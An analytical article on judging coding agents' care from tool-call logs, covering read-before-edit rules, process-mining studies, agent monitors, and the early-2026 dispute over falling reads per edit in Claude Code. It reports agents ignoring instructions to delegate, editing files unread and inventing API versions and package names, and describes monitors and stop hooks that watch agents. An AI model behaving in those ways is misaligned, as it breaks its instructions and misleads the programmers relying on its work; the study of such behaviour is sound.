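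| Arrow | Run A | Run B | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → read | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Start → edit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Read → read | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Read → edit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Edit → edit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Edit → test | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Test → read | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test → end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Read → end | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from the start and the end, the graphs of the two runs have the same arrows, and their counts differ by one in two places. A directly-follows graph records which activities directly follow each other, not longer sequences. It also ignores which file each call concerned, so it makes run B look much more like run A than it was.

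Process discovery means building a model from a log. More elaborate methods try to separate real dependencies from noise, but agents' logs are difficult for them to model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard methods tend to produce "flower models" from such logs. A flower model lets almost any activity follow any other, so it fits every run and rules out very little.

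Conformance checking compares a log with an existing model. One common score is replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that the model allows. A graph built from runs A and B together gives both a fitness of 1, because each run contributed its own arrows. Cho and colleagues built graphs from 12 public collections of agent logs and found that new runs from the same collections also fitted almost perfectly. Fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance, which is unsurprising because the graphs included both successful and failed runs. A conformance check can detect carelessness only if its model describes careful work, not just usual work.

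### Reading a file before editing it

One plausible standard of careful work is that an agent must read a file before it edits that file. Process miners call this kind of rule a precedence constraint. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, express rules for agent logs in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order. In standard notation, the rule for a file f is

¬edit(f) W read(f),

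where ¬ means "not" and W means "until, if ever". No edit of f may occur until a read of f has occurred, and if the agent never reads f, it must never edit it. The rule has to hold for each file separately, or reading `email.py` would license an edit to `cart.py`.

A run's score for obeying the rule is the fraction of its edits to existing files that the agent made after reading the file. In run A, all three edits qualify, so the score is 3/3 = 1. In run B, only the second edit to `cart.py` qualifies, so the score is 1/3. One minus this score is the share of edits made without a prior read. Benvanik's complaint about Claude Code uses a version of that share.

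Counting files instead of edits gives a harsher result. Run A satisfies the rule for both files, and run B satisfies it for neither, because a later read does not undo the first blind edit. Elkoussy and Perez score compliance this way, subtracting the violated constraints' share of the total weight from 1. With one equally weighted constraint per file, run A scores 1 and run B scores 0. The two scores can differ widely in a long run. An agent that edits a file blind, then reads it and edits it 20 more times, scores 20/21 by edits and 0 by files.

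The precedence score has some advantages over a ratio. Reading irrelevant files, or reading the right file too late, does not raise it. A program can also check it during the run, because a violation is definite as soon as the agent proposes the edit. A program can tell whether an agent has broken the rule "test after every edit" only when the run is over.

Reads through the shell or by a sub-agent should count, as they should in a ratio. New files have to be exempt because there is nothing to read. An earlier read may not be enough if the user or a code formatter has changed the file since.

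### Mining the runs of real agents

Researchers first used process mining to find out what agents did, without assessing whether the agents were careful. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) had a small system calculate 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5 in 290 runs. The system had a manager, an agent that broke up expressions and an agent that calculated, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. They treated each run as a case and each pairing of an agent with a tool it called as an activity. They then drew one graph of the order and frequency of the calls, and another of which calls seemed to depend on others, inferred from their timing.

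In most runs, the manager did arithmetic itself, although its instructions were to delegate only. The calculator sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses because the model had added parentheses to a sum that had none. To distinguish intended from accidental variation, Fournier and colleagues had a language model search the system's instructions for a passage that would explain a given fork in the graph. Giving the manager an empty list of tools didn't fully stop it from calculating, but stricter instructions did.

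They also calculated that a 95 percent chance of seeing a path that agents take once in a hundred runs requires at least 299 runs, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ < 0.05. A rare but dangerous shortcut could easily be missing from a few dozen logs. But the experiment used a single toy task and did not test whether unusual paths led to wrong answers. A follow-up, *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026), did use passing and failing runs. It looked for differences in what the agents wrote at each step and turned them into extra instructions, which raised accuracy on a set of research tasks by 5.2 percentage points. That gain came from the content of the steps rather than their order.

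In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to 4,000 coding runs. They ran two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Their method, Graphectory, turns each run into a graph with one node per distinct action, so that a repeated action shows up as a loop. A second set of arrows records how the agent moved between directories, files and blocks of code.

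Each graph is then shortened to a string of phases: L for localization (finding the fault), P for patching and V for validation. A call's phase can depend on earlier calls. For example, a test run counts as localization before the first patch and as validation afterwards. On one Django task, an agent running the small model Devstral produced L₅P₅LPV, meaning five localization steps, five patching steps, then one step of each phase. An agent running DeepSeek-V3 produced L₆P and submitted its change without testing it, but both agents solved the task.

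Across all the runs, resolved runs nearly always ended in validation, while unresolved runs often ended in localization or patching. With SWE-agent and Devstral, the most common pattern on easy tasks was L₂PV in resolved runs and L₅PVPV in unresolved ones. The unresolved runs had more localization before the first patch and a second round of patching, so looking for a low investigation-to-action ratio would not have identified them.

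The differences were much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models. On tasks of medium difficulty in SWE-agent, its most common pattern was L₆PVLV when it succeeded and L₇PVLV when it failed. Measures of the graph's size and loops also mostly did not distinguish its successes from its failures. If this holds for the stronger models released since, the order of phases will be of little use for identifying their failed runs.

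Liu, Chen and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the graph while the agent works. It looks for skipped or misordered phases, loops, and long stretches in one phase, and sends the agent a message when it finds one. They tested it on 86 cases in which agents running the three weaker models had repeatedly shown such problems. The share of cases resolved rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The comparison somewhat favors the monitor, because without it a case counted as resolved only if the agent succeeded in every repeated run that showed the problem. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the order, since the monitor also broke up nearly all the loops.

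One of the monitor's rules flags an agent as possibly stuck after five steps of navigation without an edit. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, Claude 4 Sonnet took longer than that on average to make its first edit, so the rule could interrupt a strong agent during a useful investigation.

### Four-step sequences in successful and failed runs

Short sequences of actions may be more informative than phases, which are coarse. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) counted every sequence of four consecutive actions in each run. They sampled 40 runs from each of three agents, and about 10 of each agent's runs had succeeded.

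RepairAgent's successful runs alternated between writing a fix and explaining or exploring the code, while its failed runs often had several fixes in a row. OpenHands succeeded more often when it mixed gathering context, fixing and testing. Its failed runs had more repeated searching and exploring, or repeated rounds of fixing and testing with no other steps in between. In AutoCodeRover's successful runs, the most common sequences combined various kinds of explaining and exploring, often followed by a fix.

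These failures would push an investigation-to-action ratio in opposite directions. Consecutive fixes lower it, as in RepairAgent, and consecutive searches raise it, as in OpenHands. Both involve repetition without progress, which an analyst can see in the sequence of calls but not in the totals.

The evidence is thin, though. AutoCodeRover averaged six steps per run, and a six-step run contains only three four-step sequences, so the patterns in its successful runs come from about 30 sequences. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22, so the failed runs had more chances to repeat steps. Bouzenia and Pradel did not compare successes and failures on the same tasks, and they note that their results show association, not cause. The models were also already old in 2025. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, which often made trivial mistakes, and its behavior may not be a good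 guide to how current agents behave.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that comes closer to testing cause. It collected 21,120 SWE-agent runs with four models while varying the plan in the agent's instructions. The standard plan was to navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The score for order is based on when each phase first occurs, and it is the largest share of phases that are in the right order. If navigation starts at step 5, reproduction at 1, patching at 8 and validation at 10, the last three are in order, and the score is 3/4.

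Runs that resolved their task generally followed the standard plan more closely. Removing the plan from the instructions lowered the success rate, and reminding the agent of the plan every five steps raised it. But a bad plan was worse than none, and adding sensible phases early on could also hurt performance when they did not suit the model's way of working. A fixed order can therefore help an agent without being the best for every agent.

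### How much order adds

Cho and colleagues compare order and counts most directly. They trained classifiers to predict which SWE-agent runs would fail, and scored each by the chance that it gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. A classifier using run length and the counts and variety of activities scored 0.720, and one using features tied to each state of the directly-follows graph scored 0.799.

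Most of that advantage disappeared in a fairer comparison. When both sets of features used the same kind of classifier, and the simpler set included everything computed from the sequence, the graph features scored 0.813 and the simpler set scored 0.793. Even the remaining 0.02 may not all be due to order, because the graph features also include message lengths and error rates. Including two previous activities in each state instead of one slightly worsened the average prediction across the datasets. So order seems to add a little to the prediction of failure, at least when an analyst summarizes it by types of activity and ignores which files the calls concern.

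Much of the order in a log may also come from the scaffold and the task. In a set of customer-service tasks, a single graph built from the runs of four models fitted every one of them perfectly. An analyst who compares sequences from two different scaffolds may be measuring the scaffolds rather than the agents.

A wider difficulty is that agents can reach a good result by many routes. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies, published between 2024 and August 2026, on how to record agents' logs, structure them and mine them for problems. They conclude that any verdict on a run depends on the standard applied, and that the same run can satisfy one standard and violate another. Checks against expected steps work only as well as those steps cover the legitimate routes. DeepSeek-V3's untested Django fix broke Graphectory's rules but was correct.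 Whether it was careless depends on how much reason the agent had to be confident in the fix, which the phase string L₆P does not record.

The same applies to reading before editing. If an agent searches for an outdated web address and the search prints every line containing it, the agent has seen all it needs to replace the address in 30 files. A strict precedence score would still be 0, because the agent didn't open the files first. Requiring it to open all 30 would take time and probably change nothing.

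Wang and colleagues also warn that logs in the same format may not mean the same thing. A read in one scaffold may return a whole file, while SWE-agent's original viewer returned only part of one. With that viewer, an agent could open the top of a long file, edit a function near the bottom that it had never seen, and still obey the rule.

An agent may open the right lines and not use them. Bouzenia and Pradel labeled by hand whether the result of each action influenced the next one. In RepairAgent's successful runs, 0.9 percent of results had no influence, compared with 6.5 percent in its failed runs. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 21.7 and 27.2 percent. These figures cover all actions, not only reads, and a result that did not affect the next action may have mattered later. But a precedence rule would count a read that the agent ignored the same as one it used.

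Some editing tools partly check whether an agent knows the text it is changing. They require the agent to quote the exact text it wants to replace, and the edit fails if that text is not in the file. Liu, Chen and colleagues found such failures more often in unresolved runs. A successful replacement is some evidence that the agent knew the passage, though it may have memorized the passage in training.

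Intervening would be a stronger test. Wang and colleagues point out that most studies infer the cause of a failure from logs alone, while a few change the suspected step and rerun the rest of the task. For an edit without a prior read, a researcher could insert the missing read just before the edit and let the agent continue. If the agent made the same edit every time, the read would have had no value for that decision, and skipping it would have done no harm.

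## The fall in reads per edit in Claude Code in early 2026

The ratio became widely known after a team of programmers who thought Claude Code had got worse looked for the reason in their own logs, without running an experiment. In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted the result as a complaint on GitHub. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that Claude had become so much worse that nobody could rely on it for complex engineering work. The figures came from the logs of Ben Vanik, who also published them as benvanik. They cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1, in four projects involving C code, compilers and graphics drivers.

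### What the logs showed

Vanik splits the nine weeks into a good period, a transition, a degraded period and a late one.

| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 | Mar 24 – Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | about 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Edits without a recent read of the file | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| User interrupts per 1,000 calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
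| Visible reversals per 1,000 calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

An interrupt is the user pressing Escape to stop the agent. A reversal is a phrase like "oh wait" or "let me reconsider" in the agent's output. Vanik also describes damage that reading the file would have prevented, such as agents inserting new code between a function and the comment that explained it.

The ratio fell because daily edits grew elevenfold while daily reads grew three and a half times. The 72 unread edits in the good period were 6.2 percent of its edits, which implies about 1,160 edits, or 83 a day. The same calculation gives about 14,900 edits for March 8 to 23, or 930 a day. Reads rose from roughly 540 a day to 1,900. Hasty agents would produce this pattern, but so would a team that had finished studying a problem and begun to write code in bulk.

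The other signs of trouble matter for that reason. The weakest comes from a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs when the agent is about to end its turn. Vanik's script searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point". If it found one, it blocked the stop and sent the agent an instruction to keep working. Vanik reports 173 such blocks in the 17 days after March 8 and none before.

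But he added each phrase after an incident, so the list would inevitably fit the weeks in which he compiled it. If the hook did not yet exist in February, it could not have fired then. An agent can also have a good reason to use one of the phrases. The largest group caught agents blaming a failure on something that predated their own changes, which is sometimes true. The total is also uncertain, because the blocks add up to 149 by category but 176 by day. A fairer test would be to compile the list from one set of logs and count its phrases in another.

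Interrupts are better evidence because they don't depend on a list. The good period had only about 15, but at the rate of March 8 to 23 it would have had nearly 100, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Closer supervision is a likelier explanation. Vanik had been running many agents at once, and after March 8 he went back to watching single sessions. A user who watches an agent will catch more of its mistakes even if it makes no more than before.

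### What Laurenzo's team and Anthropic blamed

Laurenzo and Vanik blamed the fall on a cut in thinking, the text the model writes for itself before it answers or calls a tool. They argued that choosing which files to read takes thought, so a model that thinks less will tend to edit immediately. They also suspected that Anthropic had concealed the cut. Between March 5 and March 12, the share of thinking blocks whose text was missing from Vanik's logs rose from 1.5 to 100 percent.

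Each block still carried a signature, a string of characters whose length had closely tracked the length of the thinking (a correlation of 0.971 over 7,146 blocks). Vanik estimates from the signatures that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After March 12 it was about 600.

This estimate measures only the length of thinking blocks, so it misses every step at which the model did no thinking. The logs have 17,871 thinking blocks for 234,760 tool calls, or about one block for every 13 calls.

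Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and copied his reply to the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said that the redaction changes only what users see, not the thinking itself. He added that if Claude analyzed stored logs, it would find no thinking text and might wrongly conclude that no thinking had taken place. He named two changes that could have reduced thinking. On February 9, with the launch of the model Opus 4.6, Claude Code began to use adaptive thinking by default, which lets the model decide how long to think. On March 3, the default effort setting for Opus 4.6 became medium. Cherny said this was because users had complained that Claude used too many tokens on each task (Fortune, 2026).

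Cherny offered a further explanation in a second reply, after reading five transcripts from another user. Claude had made up an API version number, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. The user had run every session at high effort, so the new default had not caused these errors. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made them, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off temporarily.

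The comparison is useful because the user and the effort setting stayed the same from turn to turn. The three invented items are all things an agent can usually look up, so the turns do look careless. But five transcripts that a user picked out as failures are a small and biased sample, and Cherny did not say how often turns without reasoning turned out fine. Among other users who tried his suggestion, one reported a huge improvement and another saw the same kinds of mistakes.

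The company's full account came on April 23. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product and none to the model:

- On March 4, the default effort went from high to medium, because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, Anthropic began to delete old thinking from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The fix came on April 10.
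- On April 16, a new instruction told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100. One test later showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic's own testing had missed all of this. InfoQ (2026) gives three reasons: staff used different builds from the public, the deletion bug affected only sessions left idle, and the tests were too narrow to reveal a 3 percent drop. The developer Simon Willison (2026) took the account as confirmation that the complaints had a real basis and that the fault was in the software around the models. That is a fair conclusion about the complaints in general, but it leaves open whether the three changes explain the fall in Vanik's ratio.

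### The explanations against the weekly figures

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | Logs begin January 30 |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort drops to medium; redaction begins |
| March 9 | 2.2 | Redaction reaches all blocks |
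| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Deletion bug begins |
| March 30 | 1.6 | Logs end April 1 |

The ratio more than halved between the weeks of February 2 and February 16, before any of the three changes that Anthropic lists. The first two changes can explain at most the later decline, from 2.8 to 1.6. The third came after the logs end, so it cannot explain any of the decline.

The deletion bug probably explains little of the fall either. It started a week before the end of the logs, and a separate change to how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The remaining candidate, the change in default effort from high to medium, is unlikely to explain the whole 43 percent drop after mid-February. In Badertdinov and Golubev's benchmark runs, moving a later Claude model from low effort to extra high raised its reads per change only from about 1.2 to 1.6,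 and a single step from high to medium would presumably matter less. Vanik does not say which effort setting he used, and if he had kept it on high, the new default would not have affected him.

Redaction also fits the dates poorly as an explanation. Most of the fall in reads per edit happened before the first block was redacted, although Vanik opens the report by stating that the rollout of redaction "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality.

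A real cut in thinking fits the February figures much better, since the estimated length of thinking and the reads per edit both dropped sharply that month. In March, the estimate stayed between 560 and 600 characters, but reads per edit kept falling and interrupts tripled. Shorter thinking might explain the February decline, but something else must explain the March decline, unless the number of steps with no thinking was growing undetected.

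Of the changes Anthropic's staff named, only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the fall. The match is imperfect, because the ratio was still 5.2 in the week adaptive thinking became the default. The change also arrived with a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which makes their effects hard to separate. Opus 4.6 wrote Vanik's report for him, and the report describes "my own Read:Edit ratio" falling from 6.6 to 2.0. But Opus 4.6 came out in February and the logs begin in January, so an earlier model must have produced some of the baseline. Vanik does not separate the ratio by model, so part of the apparent decline may be a difference between two models.

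Some users suspected a shortage of computing power, and Orosz (2026) also raised the question in *The Pulse*. Vanik looked for evidence of a shortage by comparing the length of thinking at different times of day. After redaction, the estimated median ranged from 373 characters at 7 p.m. Pacific time to 988 at 11 p.m., excluding two early-morning hours that had higher medians but at most 50 blocks each. He interprets the variation as rationing at busy hours. But people do different work at different hours, and the length of thinking varies with the work when the model sets it. Overall, thinking blocks were 18 percent shorter off-peak than during working hours. If computing power were rationed at busy hours, they should have been longer. Anthropic says that it never degrades its models on purpose and that the systems running them were unaffected.

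### One team's logs

Vanik's ratio may have fallen because his work changed, whereas all of these tests assume that it measured something about Claude. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE, a compiler project. In early March he moved to between five and ten or more sessions at a time across ten projects. Some kinds of work need few reads, and adding more of that work lowers the overall ratio even when the agent behaves as before. For example, in the Claude Code session that Rhizome Lab analyzed, from January 2026 or earlier, the agent made only 0.65 reads per edit.

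The timing counts against this objection, because the steepest fall came in February and the expansion in March. So do the sizes of the projects. The ratio covers three parts of IREE and one other project, Bureau. Whichever two parts of IREE Vanik had worked on in February, they accounted for at least 40 percent of March's requests to the model in those four projects. If edits were divided in the same way as requests, and work on those two parts had stayed at 6.6 reads per edit, the overall ratio would have been at least 0.4 × 6.6 ≈ 2.6, even if the agents had read nothing in the other two projects. The actual ratio was lower, so the balance between reading and editing must also have changed within the old projects.

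Third, Vanik stopped running many agents at once. Subtracting the calls of the first three periods from the total leaves about 13,000 for the last nine days, or 1,400 a day, compared with 6,000 a day before. If running many agents at once had caused the fall in reads per edit, the ratio should have risen when Vanik stopped, but it stayed at 2.0 or below.

None of these replies addresses a change in the kind of work within a project. A programmer starting on a new part of a compiler may have the agent study the existing code for two weeks and then write code for a month. The ratio would fall steeply when the writing began, through no fault of the agent. Vanik's extreme first week, at 21.8, looks like the start of such a sequence, although it has only three days of logs. Earlier logs might show whether the ratio fell the same way during previous projects, but Claude deleted the ones from January.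 Laurenzo and Vanik remember January as the best month, so they have no figures to support their memory of how Claude used to work.

The baseline is small, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall from 6.6 reads per edit to 2.8. With about 7,600 reads and 1,160 edits, the 95 percent range around 6.6 is 6.2 to 7.0. Even if similar calls came in bursts that cut the effective sample size to a twentieth, the range would be 5.0 to 8.7, still well above 2.8. The more serious limit is that the baseline covers only two weeks of one person's work.

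The share of unread edits may have grown partly because Vanik's agents delegated more of their reading to sub-agents. If a sub-agent reads a file and the main agent edits it, the edit will be counted as unread when only the main agent's history is checked. Long sessions would have a similar effect, since a read from hours earlier no longer counts as recent. Claude Code normally blocks edits to files that the agent has never opened, so many of the 5,028 unread edits in the degraded period probably arose in one of these ways and were less reckless than the term "unread" suggests.

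Claude wrote the report from Vanik's data, in the voice of a model pleading for its ability to think, and attributed nearly every bad sign to reduced thinking. The report also contains mistakes. It marks 1.7 as the lowest weekly ratio, though 1.6 appears two rows below. It lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 resulting requests to the model, which is impossible if each prompt needs at least one request. This undermines its claim that requests rose 80-fold between February and March for the same human effort. The reads-per-edit figures are more reliable. The report separately gives reads and edits as percentages of all calls, and dividing the read percentages by the edit percentages gives 6.5, 2.9 and 2.0, almost the same as the published ratios.

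It is harder to tell how much harm the lower ratio did, because Vanik has no count of wrong edits or broken builds. His account of February fits poorly with the view that fewer reads meant worse work. For the last two weeks of that month, the ratio was about 3, half its earlier level. Yet he describes the February workflow as "proven and productive", with 191,000 lines of merged code, and he was confident enough in it to take on many more agents in March. Elsewhere, though, he says that February "started sliding". Either the drop from 6 to 3 was an early sign of trouble that became obvious some three weeks later, or it did little damage and something else went wrong in March. One team's record cannot show which, because nearly every measure in it worsened steadily over time, and any two measures that do so will appear to be connected.

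### After April 1

Logs from later in April could have helped distinguish between the explanations. If the effort setting was responsible, reads per edit should have risen after April 7, but only to the level of late February. If adaptive thinking was responsible, they should have stayed low except for users who switched it off. If the team's own work had changed, neither the April 7 change nor switching off adaptive thinking should have made a difference.

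According to the blog Rentier Digital, Laurenzo's team had already moved to another company's product, so it probably has no such logs. No other series of reads per edit that spans the fixes seems to have appeared. One place to look is SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of about 4,300 sessions from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues' own daily work with Claude Code and Codex. Its Claude Code logs have about 1.7 Read calls for each Edit call, lower than the average for Vanik's degraded period, so a ratio near 2 is not alarming in itself. The evidence of trouble in Vanik's logs is the fall from his own earlier level and the rise in interrupts and reversals.

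Anthropic is in the best position to find the cause. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and judged success by evidence such as passing tests and committed work. Those months include the weeks before Opus 4.6, the February fall and the April fixes. Comparing reads per edit and success rates across these dates, for the same users and similar tasks, would show whether the fall extended beyond one team and whether more sessions failed as a result.

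## Whether agents that look first succeed more often

Vanik had no count of failed changes to compare with his ratio. Benchmark logs supply one, since hidden tests grade every run. Researchers have used such logs to compare successes with failures, but their results seem to conflict, partly because they answer different questions:

- Do agents that look more solve more tasks than other agents?
- Does a single agent look more on the tasks it solves than on the tasks it fails?
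- When several runs attempt the same task, do the runs with more looking succeed more often?

Comparing agents and comparing runs on the same task can give opposite answers, even in the same data. Choosing between two agents requires the first comparison, and judging whether a run is going wrong requires the second.

### How difficulty can reverse an association

Imagine an agent that attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and usually looks for longer before editing when the task is hard.

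| | Long look before editing | Short look before editing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 19 of 20 solved (95%) | 72 of 80 solved (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 32 of 80 solved (40%) | 6 of 20 solved (30%) |
| All tasks | 51 of 100 solved (51%) | 78 of 100 solved (78%) |

Runs with a long look succeed more often on both easy and hard tasks. But in the bottom row, which combines all tasks, their success rate is 27 percentage points lower, because four fifths of them were on hard tasks. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would advise the agent to look less, which might be bad advice for every task.

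In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for all three agents they studied, by between 12.6 percent (SWE-agent on one set of tasks) and 82.5 percent (OpenHands on another). They suggested that developers could save computing power by stopping hopeless runs early. But they compared successes on some tasks with failures on others, so the failed runs may have been longer because their tasks were harder.

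Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same gap in a larger collection of 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, by 14.0 to 111.9 percent. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that few agents solved. Difficulty therefore makes runs both longer and more likely to fail, so run length and failure would be correlated even if length had no effect on the outcome.

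Task difficulty distorts measures of looking just as it distorts run length, which also includes edits and tests. Shu and colleagues found streaks of ten or more searches and reads, with no edit or test between them, in 56.1 percent of failed runs and 41.1 percent of successful ones. Such streaks were twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones. Because the failed runs included more of the hard tasks, difficulty alone would produce about 6 points of the 15-point gap. It probably accounts for more, because the calculation sorts tasks into only three levels of difficulty.

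### Different agents on the same task

To hold difficulty fixed, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the average lengths of successful and failed runs on each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. The association reversed, with successful runs longer on 263 of the tasks, or 63 percent. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps, compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

This comparison removes differences in task difficulty but introduces differences in ability, because each agent attempted each task once and the successful and failed runs on a task therefore always come from different agents. If only three agents solve a task, they will usually be strong ones. If strong agents tend to take more steps, the successful runs will be longer whether or not the extra steps helped. At least one strong model, Claude 4 Sonnet, does take more steps, with a median run of 56 in SWE-agent and 60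 in OpenHands, well above both averages.

The reversal is good evidence that a long run is not in itself a sign of failure. It does not show that a failed run would have succeeded if the agent had kept going, or that extra reading would have helped.

Later work can blur this distinction. In one sentence, *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, credits Mehtiyev and Assunção with finding that the link between length and failure reverses once difficulty is controlled, and that gathering context separates success from failure. But the finding about context comes from comparing agents without controlling for their ability.

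### Agents that edit late

In that comparison, agents that looked first tended to solve more tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the average step at which each agent made its first edit with the share of tasks it solved. The rank correlation was +0.68, where +1 would mean that a later-editing agent always solved more tasks. The share of its first ten steps that an agent spent on edits had a correlation of −0.78 with success. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain these figures, because the agents attempted the same tasks, apart from a few missing runs.

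It is much less clear that looking first caused agents to succeed more often. The correlation of 0.68 comes from only 19 agents, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Even that interval is too narrow, because several agents share a model or a scaffold and so are not independent.

The larger problem is that the models differ in ability. The agent that edits at step 0 runs Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and solved 15.1 percent of the tasks. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5, released more than a year and a half later, makes its first edit at step 9.4 on average and solved over 78 percent. Models improved at nearly everything in that time, so any habit that newer models share would show a similar correlation. Reading first may be one cause of the improvement, or training may have produced the habit and the better code separately.

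Within SWE-agent, changing the model changed the share of tasks solved by up to 51.5 percentage points. Among the stronger agents, the timing of the first edit explains little of the difference in success. The OpenHands agent with Claude 4 Sonnet makes its first edit at almost the same point as the Claude Opus 4.5 agent, but it solved only 70.4 percent of the tasks.

Mehtiyev and Assunção nevertheless propose using the opening steps as an early warning. A monitor would flag a run, before it uses much computing power, if the agent starts editing too soon. Another of their results weakens this proposal. The habits of six agents barely varied with the number of lines that the correct fix changes. Whether the fix is small or large, the Claude 3 Opus agent edits at once and the Claude 4 Sonnet agent waits until about step 9.5.

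A monitor that flags any run with an edit before step 5 would flag nearly all of the Claude 3 Opus agent's runs, including the 15 percent that succeed. It would flag few of the Claude 4 Sonnet agent's runs, although 30 percent of that agent's runs fail. The flags would mostly show which model was running, which the user already knows.

The flat lines are averages, so individual runs may still vary. An agent might be more likely to fail when it edits earlier than it usually does, and a correlation based on one average per agent cannot show that. The number of changed lines is also a poor guide to difficulty, since Mehtiyev and Assunção list tiny fixes that no agent found. Agents may adapt to difficult tasks in ways that the plots miss. In Shu and colleagues' data, agents had longer streaks of reading on hard tasks, which suggests that they do adapt.

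### Passing and failing runs on the same task

Testing whether looking first predicts a run's outcome requires many attempts at the same task. CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of coding-agent logs, contains such attempts. In March 2026, analysts used its 413,278 runs to test more than 30 possible signs of success or failure. One part of the collection has only successful runs, and excluding it left about 258,000 runs for comparison. Most of the results below come from a part of the collection with 77,169 runs.

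The analysts took every task with at least one passing and one failing run and formed every possible pair of a pass and a fail. They then checked whether a habit distinguished the two runs in each pair. Suppose that a task has two passing runs, A and B, and three failing runs, C, D and E, and that the habit appears only in A and E. The six pairs divide as follows:

- A with C and A with D count in favor of the habit, because only the passing run has it.
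- B with E counts against it, because only the failing run has it.
- A with E, B with C and B with D are uninformative, because both runs have the habit or neither does.

The concordance is the share of informative pairs that count in favor, which is 2/3 here. A habit unrelated to success would score about 50 percent. The analysts accepted a sign as real only if it scored above 55 percent and was statistically significantly associated with the outcome across all runs.

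When a failing run was paired at random with a successful run from a different task, the failing run had more shell commands 70 percent of the time. When both runs were on the same task, which controls for difficulty, the figure fell to 53 percent.

Four of the habits they tested concern looking before editing:

| Habit | Informative pairs in which the passing run has it |
|---|---|
| Viewing a file before editing it | 48.2% |
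| Searching before editing | 47.5% |
| Making the first edit within the first 15 percent of the run | 42.8% |
| A high ratio of edits to file views | 42.3% |

Viewing and searching before editing both score close to chance in the table, yet the analysts list them among four good human practices that are reversed for agents. By the analysts' own standard, a reversal should require a score below 45 percent, and neither habit comes near that.

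The figures for the first edit and the edit-to-view ratio favor looking first. In informative pairs, the run that was slower to make its first edit passed 57.2 percent of the time, and the run with the lower edit-to-view ratio passed 57.7 percent of the time. The list gives the opposite habits, a quick first edit and a high edit-to-view ratio, because the analysts had classed them as good practice, under the headings "decisive action" and "action-oriented". The scores for those habits therefore fall below 45 percent.

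The edit-to-view ratio is essentially the inverse of the read-to-edit ratio, so this is the most direct evidence on whether the read-to-edit ratio predicts success on the same task. When difficulty is held fixed, runs with a low read-to-edit ratio fail more often. The association is weak, and far from enough to judge a single run by, but it is slightly stronger than the one for early testing, which the analysts present as their main finding.

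Even this result is uncertain, because whether an edit counts as quick depends on how far through the run it comes. An agent that makes its first edit at call 10 and finishes at call 50 has edited 20 percent of the way through. If the fix fails and the agent keeps working until call 100, the same edit comes at 10 percent and counts as quick. A failure can therefore make the opening of a run look hasty by lengthening the run. The distortion is probably modest, because failing runs had only slightly more shell commands than passing runs on the same task.

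The edit-to-view ratio has a similar weakness if it covers the whole run. An agent whose first fix fails will often edit the same file several more times, so the failure itself can raise the ratio.

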